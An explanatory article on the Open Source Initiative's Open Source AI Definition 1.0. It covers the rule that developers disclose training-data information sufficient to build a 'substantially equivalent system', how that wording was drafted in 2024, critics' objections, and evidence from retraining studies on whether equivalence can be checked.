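# The "substantially equivalent system" test in the Open Source AI Definition

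## What the definition asks for, and why it asks for information about data

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a standard for deciding whether an artificial intelligence system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the older Open Source Definition for software, released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. It requires developers to provide "sufficiently detailed" information about their training data, enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but they do not have to publish the data itself. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) likewise summarises the clause as requiring information about the data but not the data.

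This "equivalence test" determines whether a developer who withholds training data may still call the result open source. It applies to complete systems, models and model parameters, so a developer cannot avoid it by releasing only a model or its parameters and labeling the release accordingly. Version 1.0 is still the current text, although the OSI is seeking views on the definition's future through its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of small meetings planned to start in Raleigh, North Carolina, in October 2026.

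### What stands in for source code

A machine-learning model starts as a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers. Training code repeatedly runs examples (the training data) through it and adjusts the numbers until the outputs are roughly what the developer wants. The final numbers are the weights. Running the model requires the weights and some inference code, but not the training data or the training code. A developer can therefore post the weights for download and withhold everything else, and the result is called an open-weight model.

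The OSAID measures such a release against four freedoms, which the OSI took from the free software movement: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its parts, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. People who download only the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own examples. The OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) acknowledges this but says that weights alone fall short, mainly for studying and modifying the system. Its example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which was released with its training data and with checkpoints, the saved states from partway through training. Researchers inserted new information into the data and watched the model memorise or forget it, which they could not have done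 with only the final weights.

For ordinary software, the freedom to study and modify a program rests on point 2 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, which requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Without this rule, a vendor could supply only a compiled program, which runs but is nearly unreadable, and so is of little use to anyone who wants to study or modify it. Point 2 also forbids deliberately obfuscated code for the same reason.

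The preferred form of a trained model is much less obvious. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* (the FAQ), the Open Source Initiative (OSI) admits that nobody had a clear answer when it started work. It rejects the idea that training data is a model's source code. Humans write the Linux kernel line by line and can reliably rebuild it from what they wrote, whereas a language model acquires its behaviour in training, which even its makers struggle to repeat exactly. In the forum thread *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a participant with some 25 years in Debian, the volunteer project behind a free Linux distribution, argued that the answer depends on what a person wants to do. Someone adapting a model wants the weights, since retraining from scratch is far beyond most budgets, while someone trying to understand it starts to care about the data. The participant added that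 Debian's members had been arguing over "preferred form" for ordinary software since at least 2003 without settling it.

The OSI's answer is a bundle. The preferred form of a machine-learning system must include:

- data information, meaning the disclosure about the training data that has to meet the equivalence test;
- code, meaning the complete source code for training and running the system, including a full specification of how the developer processed and filtered the data;
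- parameters, meaning the weights and other configuration settings.

The code must carry an OSI-approved licence. For the other two, the OSI wrote "OSI-approved terms" because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers them or what legal instrument would make them open, as it explains in its FAQ about parameters.

### The data clause

The clause on data information has two layers. The equivalence test comes first. Then comes a sentence beginning "In particular, this must include", with three items:

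1. A complete description of all the training data, unshareable data included. It has to cover where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, how people labelled it, and how the developer processed and filtered it.
2. A list of all publicly available training data, and where to obtain it.
3. A list of any training data that other people could get from a third party, with directions for getting it, even if the third party charges a fee.

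The wording suggests that a developer could supply all three items and still fail the test. "Must include" sets a minimum, and a minimum can fall short of its purpose. The neighbouring clauses on code and parameters introduce their lists with "for example", so the drafters evidently chose firmer wording for data, but it is firmer in the sense that no item may be missing. If the three items were always enough, the general test that precedes them would be redundant.

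On the other hand, developers need to know when they have met the requirement, and they can check this against three concrete items but not against "sufficiently detailed". The items are also demanding. Someone with a complete description of the data, details of where to get it and the full processing code would usually be well placed to build something similar.

The OSI's checklist for reviewers favours the first reading. According to the checklist, a developer who releases the datasets themselves should satisfy the data requirement. This only makes sense if the test decides whether the requirement is met and the listed items are a means of passing it, because a dataset alone doesn't include an account of how anyone selected or labelled it. If the datasets are missing, the reviewer has to "extrapolate" from a research paper, a technical report or a data card (a structured summary of a dataset)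 whether the requirement is met. The OSI lists this among the checklist's known limitations as "subject to interpretation", so a developer who provides documents for every listed item may still not meet the requirement.

Suppose a developer accurately lists every web page in a training set on the day of release, and two years later a third of the addresses no longer work. The developer provided all three required items correctly at release. Whether a skilled person could still build an equivalent system depends on how replaceable the missing pages are, and the definition does not specify the date at which the test applies.

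### Four classes of data

The FAQ sorts training data into four classes by what the law lets a developer do with it. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper written in partnership with the OSI, uses the same classes and gives examples of the first three. The table compares the duty under the text of the definition with the duty under the FAQ.

| Class | Example | Text of OSAID 1.0 | The OSI's FAQ |
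|---|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | OpenStreetMap | Describe it, list it and state where to obtain it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | Describe it, list it and state where to obtain it | Disclose it, with full details on where to obtain it |
| Obtainable: others can acquire it, perhaps for a fee | ImageNet, a collection of images | Describe it, list it and state where to obtain it | Disclose it, with full details on where to obtain it |
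| Unshareable: the developer cannot pass it on | Patient records | Describe it completely | Reveal it in enough detail that a hospital could build a dataset of identical structure from its own patients |

The hospital example shows how the test is supposed to work when the data can't be shared. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' scans. It publishes the code and the weights, and explains which patients it included, what the scans look like, and who labelled them and how. A second hospital then follows that description to gather its own scans and trains its own model, without either hospital sharing patient records.

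The example assumes that the skilled person has access to comparable data. The FAQ defines that person by "current knowledge, experience and competence", but an engineer with all three and no patient data could build nothing from the clinic's description. When data can't be shared, a system can pass the test only if the skilled person also has such access, a condition that appears nowhere in the definition.

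### The OSI's differing accounts

In the first row of the table, the definition's text and the FAQ disagree about open data. The text requires a description of the data and an entry in a list, while the FAQ says the data "must be shared". Elsewhere in the FAQ, and in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*, the Open Source Initiative counts "all legally shareable data used in the training process" as part of the preferred form. But another FAQ answer says practitioners do not necessarily use training data when they modify a trained model.

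Later statements of the data requirement differ. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives it as "the complete training data (or detailed information enabling its reproduction, when distribution isn't possible)". This is stricter than the definition, which requires only enough information to build a substantially equivalent system. Under the report's wording, developers must release the data if they can, and any information they provide instead must be enough to reproduce the data itself. The OSI's page on open weights is similar, and lists the training dataset as released "when legally allowed". By September 2026 the OSI was describing open source AI as releasing "either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was built", without limiting when a developer may choose the second.

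The gap often makes little difference. If a dataset is already online under an open licence, a pointer to it is nearly as good as a copy. The gap matters for data that a developer holds and could lawfully release, but that nobody else offers. For example, a company might generate millions of synthetic practice problems with one model to train another. Assuming no contract prevents it, the company could share those problems, which are not publicly available or sold by a third party. The text of the definition requires the company to provide a complete description and the relevant code, while a requirement to release "all legally shareable data" would also cover the problems themselves.

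The OSI's board approved the definition, and the FAQ is commentary on it, so the definition presumably prevails. The OSI therefore sometimes publicly describes a stricter rule than the one it adopted.

### Why information and not the data

Felix Reda made the fullest legal argument for data information in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*, which began as a post in the OSI's forum during the drafting. Reda sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2019 and was director of developer policy at the code-hosting company GitHub when the OSI published the piece. Reda argues that open source software rests on the assumption that whoever releases a program holds the rights to it and can license it to others. That assumption fails for training data, because developers train on works that belong to other people, as the law in many places allows. The European Union, Japan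 and Singapore all have copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. The European exceptions permit copying the works ("reproduction") but not posting them online ("making available").

Reda's example is a website whose text is under version control, so every past version stays on record. The owner has reserved all rights but has not used the opt-out that European law provides for commercial mining. A developer may therefore copy the text and train on it, but posting the resulting dataset would infringe the owner's copyright. The developer can instead publish which version of the text they used, where, when and how they retrieved it, and how they tokenised it (cut it into the short units that a language model processes). A second developer uses this information to fetch the same text and train an equivalent system, and neither developer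 has broken the law. If the definition had required the dataset itself, the first developer could not have lawfully complied, even though the data could be reproduced exactly. Reda says the information suffices "if (and only if)" it enables a skilled person to rebuild the dataset.

The example depends heavily on version control, and most web pages change or vanish without leaving a public history. The owner might also opt out after the first developer has finished. A second developer working commercially could then no longer rely on the exception, however good the directions were. The example shows that information can be as good as the data in favourable conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

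Reda's second point is that a developer who copies a work need only obey the law of the country where the copying happens, but one who posts it online must obey the law wherever people can open the page. Even a work in the public domain in one country can be under copyright in another. Works by United States government employees are free of copyright in the United States but protected elsewhere, and the first Mickey Mouse, now in the American public domain, is still under copyright in Germany because of a treaty from 1892.

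The Open Source Initiative (OSI) used the Pile as an example in *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about a 2024 draft. The Pile, the open dataset behind the Pythia family of models, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. The OSI thought that sharing it appeared legal in Japan but was unsure about Europe. A participant in the forum thread doubted that it was legal even in Japan. That person understood Japanese law to allow the use of works for machine learning, but perhaps not the distribution of training data that people could read as ordinary works.

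Privacy law also limits what data developers can release. The OSI noted in 2025 that patients may agree to let a developer train a medical model on their records without agreeing to let the public read them. In federated learning, participants keep their data and share only model updates, so there is no central dataset to release. The OSI concluded in the FAQ that requiring full data release, as some in the open source community wanted, would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche of systems trainable on open data, while proprietary developers continued to train on everything else.

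These arguments are strong reasons to let a developer who trained on other people's copyrighted text or on patient records offer information in place of the data. They don't justify excusing a developer who holds data that is free to share, so they fit the FAQ's rule better than the definition's looser text. The looser text has one practical advantage in that nobody has to work out which data can legally be shared, and where. In 2024 the OSI objected to requiring datasets by asking whether a system whose dataset is legal only in Japan would be open source only in Japan. The same question arises if developers must release data wherever distribution is possible.

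## How the wording was settled in 2024, and why critics call it vague

The definition's loose treatment of shareable data goes back to early 2024, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was deciding which parts of a system developers must release. In its account of the drafting, the OSI recalls that it first proposed a process ending in 2025. Partners feared that by then "open source AI" would be a generic term, or that European regulators would have defined it. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also wanted the definition to come with examples of existing systems that met it, which made it hard to adopt a rule that almost no existing system could satisfy.

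### The vote on components

In February 2024 four groups of volunteers each took one system and voted on which of its components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The systems were Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model; BLOOM and Pythia, two language models from research groups; and OpenCV, a computer vision project. The OSI lists 32 members across the four groups, including two Meta employees in the Llama 2 group and three people from EleutherAI, Pythia's developer, in the Pythia group. The list of components came from the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme for grading how much of a model its developer has released.

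Training code, inference code, the model architecture, the parameters and supporting libraries were rated "required", and code for preparing the data "likely required". Training datasets were rated "maybe required", alongside testing datasets, usage documentation and research papers. The OSI put its cut-off just above "maybe". It acknowledged on its forum that it had drawn this line arbitrarily, to test whether the definition would still exclude plainly closed systems such as Llama if training data were optional. It also wanted Pythia to qualify, despite the legal trouble over the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on.

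The vote is weak support for leaving the data out. A few dozen volunteers arrived at "maybe", which the OSI treated as "no" for a trial. The FAQ later cited the groups as suggesting that, for modifying a system, the code for training and data processing was "more important" than the data. That is a fair reading of the vote, but the data could be less important than the code and still be necessary.

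The count seems sound. In September 2024 a forum discussion revealed that the Llama 2 group could vote minus one on a component while the other groups could not. The OSI removed those votes and got the same results. Critics objected more to the method. Sam Johnston, a Debian developer, said the process had ignored working groups that favoured open training data, as Cassel reported in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). The OSI replies that the vote was only meant to signal priorities, which people could then criticise in public. Some practical experience also supported the ranking. Roman Shaposhnik, a member of the Llama 2 group, told MIT Technology Review (2024) that many developers were adapting Llama 2 although Meta had released only the trained model.

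### The clause, draft by draft

The OSI built the results into draft 0.0.6, and the data clause then changed several times in under eight months.

| Draft | Date in 2024 | Data clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.6 | 10 March | "Sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained", with a list of contents. No equivalence test |
| 0.0.7.1 | Spring | The same opening under the name "data transparency". The list becomes things the information "may include" |
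| 0.0.8 | Late April | Renamed "data information". A skilled person must be able to "recreate" a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data" |
| 0.0.9 | 22 August | The same test. The information must carry licences that comply with the Open Source Definition |
| RC1 | About the start of October | "Recreate" becomes "build", and "using the same or similar data" disappears. Three mandatory items, starting with a "detailed description" of all the data |
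| RC2 | October | The "detailed description" becomes "the complete description" |
| 1.0 | 28 October | As in RC2 |

The equivalence test gave the clause a purpose it had lacked. In the forum thread *The data requirement*, a participant complained that "sufficiently detailed information" meant nothing unless the text stated what the information was for, and suggested requiring enough detail to "replicate the entire dataset". Another participant conceded that draft 0.0.6 contained only a transparency requirement in words taken from the European Union's AI Act, but asked how the suggested rule could work for federated learning, where nobody can replicate a dataset. Draft 0.0.8 avoided this problem by asking for enough detail to recreate the system rather than the dataset. The changelog in *Draft v.0.0.8 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* mentions a legal review in Gothenburg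 and the new name, but gives no reason for the test.

In that draft, the phrase "the same or similar data" meant that another developer could build an equivalent system without the original dataset. The Open Source Initiative gave the example of a developer who trains on posts licensed directly from Reddit. The system would qualify if the developer released enough information for someone else to build an equivalent one from the Reddit posts in Common Crawl. Likewise, if part of a dataset later became illegal to share, the second developer could replace that part with similar data.

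The Open Source Initiative stated its position on training data most bluntly with draft 0.0.9, calling the data "a benefit, not a requirement". It reasoned that people modifying an existing system do not need the data because the system has already learned the correlations in it. About six weeks later, in *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, the organisation shifted its emphasis. It admitted that its concern with data that developers cannot supply had left unclear the basic rule that "if you can share the data you must". It said that RC1 already contained adjustments to that effect and promised to seek views on how to express the rule better in RC2.

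The OSI meant to include in the definition the stricter rule that it sometimes describes in public, but never did. *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments* lists the changes in RC2: the word "complete", some harmonised terms for processing and filtering data, the removal of a confusing footnote and a corrected typo.

The OSI gave no specific reason for replacing "recreate" with "build". The RC1 announcement does say that reproducibility is not the aim of open source. That would explain the change, because "recreate" suggests getting the original system back, while "build" suggests making a new one that is only equivalent.

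Dropping "using the same or similar data" probably matters more. Draft 0.0.8 specified what data the skilled person would use, while the final text leaves that to the reviewer. A lenient reviewer could accept any data that would produce a substantially equivalent system, while a strict one could fail a system if nobody but its developer can obtain the necessary data. The OSI still assumes similar data in its later examples, so its intention presumably stayed the same while the wording became less definite.

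In another respect, RC1 was firmer than earlier drafts. It made three items compulsory, whereas draft 0.0.8 had introduced its list of contents with "for example, if used". RC2 then added the word "complete", which ruled out describing most of the data but omitting the awkward parts. The OSI credited that change to comments from Manset of the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, and Huang of Samsung. However, a description can cover every dataset in little detail, and the clause still begins with "sufficiently detailed".

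Even close followers of the process missed the late edits. BigDATAwire (2024) quoted the adopted text correctly on launch day. But in the Open Source Initiative's (2024) launch announcement, Ayah Bdeir, Mozilla's head of AI strategy, praised the definition for ensuring that a skilled person can "recreate" a system "using the same or similar data". That wording was two drafts out of date. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) combines the new verb with the deleted phrase. Readers evidently supply the missing words naturally, which suggests that the test is hard to understand without them.

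### Three matters of judgement

Most complaints about vagueness concern "sufficiently detailed", "skilled person" and "substantially equivalent". A participant in the forum thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* asked what counts as "equivalent" and how much "wiggle room" the word "substantially" allows. The participant also worried that a developer could use synthetic data to hide a system's true sources. The AI Act also requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, so the definition and the law would both depend on the same undefined level of detail, and companies would know to lobby over how it is defined.

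Critics objected to "skilled person" for a different reason. During discussion of draft 0.0.8, someone asked what skill has to do with acquiring data, as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) recorded in May 2024. In the thread on draft 0.0.9, a later participant asked whether the necessary skills include raising capital, finding people willing to sell data and fending off copyright lawsuits. The question is sarcastic but fair, since skill alone does not provide access to data, as the hospital example showed. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, invited alternatives such as "AI practitioner", according to a September OSI update, but changing the term would not have solved the access problem.

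LINAGORA, a company that supported the definition, also asked the OSI to define equivalence as identical outputs for identical inputs. Shuji Sado, who translated the drafts into Japanese, agreed that the term needed clarifying. According to the OSI's summary of his reply, he also pointed out that large language models cannot always guarantee identical outputs, and suggested dealing with the matter in the checklist. The FAQ later defined the skilled person, but neither it nor the definition explains equivalence.

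The OSI has defended the vagueness as deliberate. In May 2024, Julia Ferraioli and the open source team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) reopened the argument about data in the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. A reply from the OSI's side described draft 0.0.8 as "vague on purpose to resist the test of time and technology changes". It added that the intention, that practitioners must be able to retrain and improve a model, was not supposed to be vague. After the release, the OSI board member Carlo Piana made a similar point to Cassel, arguing that people still understand too little about what modifying a language model requires.

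This argument has some merit, because a rule written around downloadable datasets would have fitted federated learning badly. The older Open Source Definition also contains a term of judgement, "preferred form", and has lasted since 1998. But people rarely have to apply that term to ordinary software. They check whether the licence is on the OSI's list, and usually agree. One participant in the thread on draft 0.0.8 argued that programmers know how to write something that practically everyone will accept as open source, and doubted that AI developers would ever know how to do the same under the new definition.

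### The comparison with patent law

The OSI has also defended its wording as legal language. In its FAQ, it explains what "skilled person" means "in legal circles", and elsewhere it says the definition uses "precise legal terms". That claim seems at odds with being vague on purpose, although lawyers often use deliberately open terms such as "reasonable". Patent law similarly requires applicants to describe an invention well enough for a person skilled in the field to make it, with no formula for how much description is enough.

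That standard works in patent law because a patent office examines the description, competitors can challenge the patent in court, and past rulings give applicants a fair idea of what will pass. A patent also contains claims, which define what the skilled person must be able to make. The OSAID has no counterpart to claims, so a reviewer cannot tell in which respects the new system must be equivalent. It also has no body to rule on disputes, since the OSI reviews legal terms but declines to review individual systems.

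The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *OSI AI* (2024), criticised the OSI for making itself the "sole indispensable" gatekeeper by requiring its own approval. That fairly describes its power over legal terms, but the problem with equivalence is closer to the opposite, because nobody decides whether one system is substantially equivalent to another.

The legal meaning of "skilled person" is also uncertain. Sado warned that the term could mean different things in different countries. In the thread on draft 0.0.9, he explained that he had deliberately avoided the established patent term in his Japanese translation to prevent "futile" arguments about what counts as ordinary skill. If the official wording is meant to get its precision from patent law, at least one translation lacks that precision.

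Matija Šuklje proposed a neater fix in that discussion. Šuklje reasoned that, with ordinary software, people assume a skilled person can study and modify a program given only its source code. The AI definition should therefore require everything a skilled person needs to recreate an equivalent system, and list data information, code and weights as parts of that requirement. This would have applied the test to the whole release, whereas the adopted text applies it only to data information, which nobody could use to build a system without the code. Šuklje's version would still have needed someone to judge equivalence.

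### Whether information can replace data

Many critics would reject the clause even if the Open Source Initiative (OSI) defined every word in it. In August 2024 a forum user called thesteve0 compared a model with PostgreSQL, a widely used open source database. If every running copy of PostgreSQL vanished, it could be rebuilt from its source code, but a model's lost weights could not be rebuilt from the training code alone, because they come from the code and the data together. Another user, Shamar, went further and demanded enough data to recreate an exact copy, including the random values used in training, according to the OSI's weekly summary.

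Another user, samj, argued that randomness and hardware differences prevent byte-for-byte reproduction. Hatta considers it difficult but possible, and wants to require it. But the objection does not depend on exact reproduction, because someone who has the original data can at least see what went into the model.

That is the main concern in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, a message that a Debian developer sent to one of the project's mailing lists in October 2024. Years earlier, the developer had drafted an unofficial policy for Debian that used the name "ToxicCandy" for models with an open licence but hidden data. If such a model began inserting advertisements into its answers, the developer argued, only the company that holds the data could find the cause and produce a clean version. With ordinary software, a user could find the code responsible, delete it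 and recompile.

The argument is stronger for studying a model than for modifying it. Outsiders can often change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, as Llama 2's users did, but they cannot trace where a behaviour came from, or be confident that they have removed it, unless they know what the model was trained on. A description of the training data helps only if it mentions the cause of the behaviour.

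The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, objected on similar grounds. In Hatta's summary, it argues that an equivalent dataset is not the original one, so data information falls short of the preferred form for modification. Barker (2024) also concluded that the definition fails at its stated aim of identifying systems that people can freely use, study, modify and share. The AWS team had proposed that developers release either the original data or synthetic data with a justification for withholding the original. The Open Source Initiative rejected synthetic data as expensive and untested at scale.

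### Emacs, bone cancer and the fear of a niche

The OSI's fullest reply, *How we passed the AI conundrums*, compares unshareable data with proprietary system libraries. The text editor Emacs ran on Solaris, an operating system whose core libraries were closed, and it still runs on Apple's computers, where building it requires a proprietary compiler. Everyone accepts that Emacs is open source on both. Users who want an entirely open stack can insist on one, and buyers can likewise insist on AI built only from open data. The definition sets minimum requirements, and others may add to them.

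The comparison between training data and Solaris's libraries is weaker than it looks. Training data shaped the weights that the developer is releasing, whereas Solaris's libraries only run alongside Emacs. Anyone who reads the Emacs source code can see everything its programmers wrote.

A participant in the thread on RC1 offered a better comparison. Contracts or export controls often forbid developers in defence and chip design to publish their source code, and the participant asked whether these developers should be allowed to call their binaries open source. One reply was "definitively no". Legal obstacles therefore excuse a developer from releasing data but not code, which makes sense only if data is not a kind of source code. The critics say it is, so the Emacs analogy assumes the point in dispute.

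The second analogy is a system that recognises bone cancer from X-rays the developer cannot share. It works like the hospital example, except that the developer also supplies an anonymised sample of the data. The OSI calls the second system a "fork" that will differ slightly but still be open source. This is a good argument for letting such a system qualify, but the definition does not require the developer to supply even a sample.

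The Free Software Foundation, which maintains the original four freedoms, accepts that there can be moral reasons to withhold medical data. Cassel reported its conclusion that using a system trained on such data may be ethically excusable, but that the system is not free. The disagreement is about whether a hospital that keeps its data private may use the label, not whether it may train models.

The OSI cares about the label because it fears confining open source AI to a niche. For text, some evidence from 2024 counts against that fear. Cassel mentions a dataset of over two trillion tokens of permissively licensed text, which the French company Pleias released two weeks after the definition. Cassel also mentions models from Ai2 and the chipmaker AMD whose training data is open. But open text doesn't help a hospital, which needs medical data, and the OSI thought that even Dolma, the dataset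 behind Ai2's OLMo models, carried legal uncertainties like those of the Pile. A strict rule could therefore have excluded some of the most transparent models available.

After RC1, the forum user quaid offered a compromise in *Proposal to achieve consensus for the 1.0 release*. Version 1.0 would admit only systems trained on open data or on openly accessible data, such as public web pages. Systems that depended on purchased or unshareable data would wait for version 1.1. Quaid reasoned that the OSI could loosen a strict definition later but could hardly tighten a lax one once companies were relying on it.

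The OSI's side replied by warning again that open source AI would become a niche. They also said that nearly three years of debate had produced nothing better than RC1, and predicted that the change would confuse policymakers. The niche argument is less convincing against Quaid's version than against a demand for fully open data, because Quaid's version allowed public web pages, a large source of training text, and would have excluded mainly private and purchased collections. Other participants pointed out that some medical AI would qualify too, since researchers already publish data from clinical trials and train models on ChEMBL, an open chemistry database. One recalled that most serious users once considered free software itself an impractical niche.

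Besides its forecast, the OSI argued from principle that it had never limited open source to a few fields of use, and that a rule excluding models trained on private data would do so. Its release date was also less than a month away. The reply proposed to "agree to disagree", and the OSI released the RC2 text unchanged as version 1.0.

Opponents continued to contest the definition after its release. Three days later, Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy wrote that it "erodes" the meaning of open source. Cassel reported that Kuhn planned to stand for the OSI's board on the single issue of repealing the definition, and that he had called on others to do the same. In Debian, the mailing-list discussion resumed in November 2024 when Gerardo Ballabio asked whether the project would act or let the matter go. The reply was a plan to draft a general resolution, which is how Debian's developers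 vote on policy. The vote would concern Debian's own free software guidelines, from which the OSI derived its original definition of open source. Debian could then refuse to distribute a model that the OSI's new definition accepts.

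## Whether anyone can check that a system passes

Before the Open Source Initiative (OSI) adopted its definition, volunteers tried it on 13 AI systems whose developers described them as open. They did this from May to July 2024, in the validation phase, using drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. The earliest of these drafts did not yet contain the equivalence test. The OSI gave the volunteers a spreadsheet in which to link a licence, research paper or other document for every required component.

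Most reviewers could not finish because they could not find the documents. Amanda Casari of Google, who reviewed Ai2's OLMo with a colleague, wrote in the forum thread *Initial Report on Definition Validation* that no single place listed a system's parts and their licences, and that the pair often could not tell whether a spreadsheet entry meant a publication, a white paper or the source code. They also felt unqualified to decide whether terms for things other than software were "compliant" or "conformant" with the Open Source Definition, as they had to for six of the eleven required components. In slides for a June meeting, the Open Source Initiative (2024) conceded that much of the analysis was incomplete.

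It published these results all the same:

| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different licences | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed, for missing components or incompatible terms | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

The Open Source Initiative's own records give reasons for caution. Three of the 13 systems (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking) have no published result, while StarCoder2 has a result but is missing from the list of reviewed systems. LLM360 certified its own models. Three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, and T5 had a single reviewer. Mixtral failed because a third party's online list of how open various models are indicated that its data-processing code had no approved licence. The developers'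 involvement is understandable, since they knew where the documents were and outsiders didn't, but it made some of the passes close to self-assessment.

The volunteers checked documents, and none of the OSI's accounts mentions an attempt to build an equivalent system. A participant in the forum thread asked about this and said that even a toy example of someone rebuilding a qualifying model would help. The reply was that the validation phase was meant to confirm the hypothesis that a developer who releases the listed components has given "sufficiently detailed information". But looking for the components can establish only that they exist, not whether anyone could build a system from them.

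The review could test a narrower claim, that the drafts would classify well-known systems as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) hoped, accepting Pythia and rejecting Llama, Grok and Phi, and they did. But the OSI's FAQ also says the validation phase confirmed the volunteers' earlier view that code matters more than data for modifying a system. A search for documents provides no evidence for that view.

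### Who is left to judge

The OSI took the reviewers' difficulties as a reason to keep approving licences rather than certify systems. It says in its FAQ that the results are "not certifications of any kind" and that it will not review individual AI systems, just as it does not review software projects. It planned to continue validating the definition with partners in 2025, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Carnegie Mellon University. But the next steps it set out in late 2025 concerned data governance and included no certification scheme.

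A licence check is less useful for an AI system than for software. With software, the source code is either present or absent, and a doubtful user can usually compile it. For an AI system, the OSI can approve the terms attached to the data information without anyone checking whether the information is good enough. That judgement is left to the developer, who decides whether to use the label, and to anyone who objects afterwards.

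An OSI volunteer acknowledged in *The Open Source(ish) AI Definition (OSAID)* that developers could falsely claim compliance. The volunteer thought some ambiguity was healthy, because the older Open Source Definition is ambiguous too and years of licence reviews have clarified it. On this view, a strict approval process matters more than the wording. But the volunteer did not know what the OSI would review. If it reviews only legal terms, its decisions cannot clarify what counts as a "substantially equivalent" system.

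Part of the checking could be automated. In *The OSAID requires training data to be shared*, a participant proposed that developers put every listed file at a public address with no login. Scripts would test the links, download the files and compute a hash of each one, a short code that changes if the file changes. Developers could run the checks themselves, so the OSI would not become a bottleneck. This would work well for open data, but a script can't download patient records or determine whether a description of them is adequate.

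### What "equivalent" could mean

Suppose someone did rebuild a system. They would still need to know what to compare. "Substantially equivalent" could plausibly mean any of these:

- **Identical weights**: the new training run ends with exactly the same numbers.
- **Identical outputs**: the new system gives the same output for every input, whatever its weights.
- **Similar scores**: the new system does about as well on standard benchmarks.
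- **Same recipe**: another developer follows the same procedure with other data and gets a working system of the same kind.

Participants in the drafting asked for both identical weights and identical outputs. The best evidence against these standards comes from Pythia, one of the systems that passed. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine times each, making ten runs per size with the originals. They kept the data, code and settings the same and changed only the random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and how the training code groups documents into batches. Conditions were ideal, because the researchers had the original dataset and some of them worked for Pythia's developer, EleutherAI.

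Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent from one seed to the next, but the individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two models always choose the same answer, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If each question has four options and chance agreement is 25%, the models gave the same answer on about 62% of questions. Larger models would probably agree more, if only because two models that are both right must give the same answer. Still, two training runs of Pythia would have failed a test that required identical outputs.

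Exact reproduction is sometimes possible. Hatta cites a study that achieved it for seven deep-learning models by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. However, the makers of PyTorch, a widely used training library, do not guarantee identical results across different types of GPU or versions of the software. Even the same weights can give different outputs for the same prompt, depending on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect in 2025 and got identical output 1,000 times in a row, but its first version lost about 61% of its processing speed. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%.

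Similar scores are a more realistic standard, although somebody has to choose the benchmarks and the margin. One possible margin is the spread among repeated runs of the same recipe, such as the Pythia runs. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged any Pythia run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters fell outside that range, both after sudden spikes in training error, so a builder who followed the recipe correctly could still fail by chance.

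### Rebuilding LLaMA from its description

In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to recreate the training data of LLaMA, the first generation of Meta's Llama models, using only the description in Meta's technical report. The report names seven sources, such as Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub, and describes each in about a paragraph. The project is a closer match to the equivalence test than the retraining of Pythia, where the retrainers had the original data.

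Meta filtered Common Crawl, its largest source, with a classifier that recognised pages resembling those cited on Wikipedia, but it did not give details of the classifier or identify the exact snapshots of the web it used. The RedPajama team picked five snapshots, trained its own classifier, and set the cut-off so that the amount of surviving text roughly matched Meta's total. It also had to invent rules for discarding low-quality code. The resulting dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens.

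The team then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about a trillion of those tokens. On HELM, a collection of 16 tests, it averaged 43.1% against 47.2% for LLaMA. On another set of eight tests, the two models tied at 68.8%, but LLaMA leads by 2.4 points if one test, ARC-Easy, is left out. LLaMA's score on ARC-Easy was an oddly low 53%, behind several weaker models.

A deeper problem with comparing scores is that unrelated models can score about the same. On HELM, the rebuilt model came within about a point of Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, which other companies had developed independently, and was closer to both than to the model it was meant to reproduce. If systems four points apart count as substantially equivalent, then so do many unrelated systems.

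No one knows for certain why the rebuilt model fell short. Weber and colleagues suspect that missing details were the cause, but they also trained on a supercomputer with older GPUs, which forced them to use a less stable number format and a lower learning rate. A developer accused of giving too little information could therefore blame the equipment used for the rebuild.

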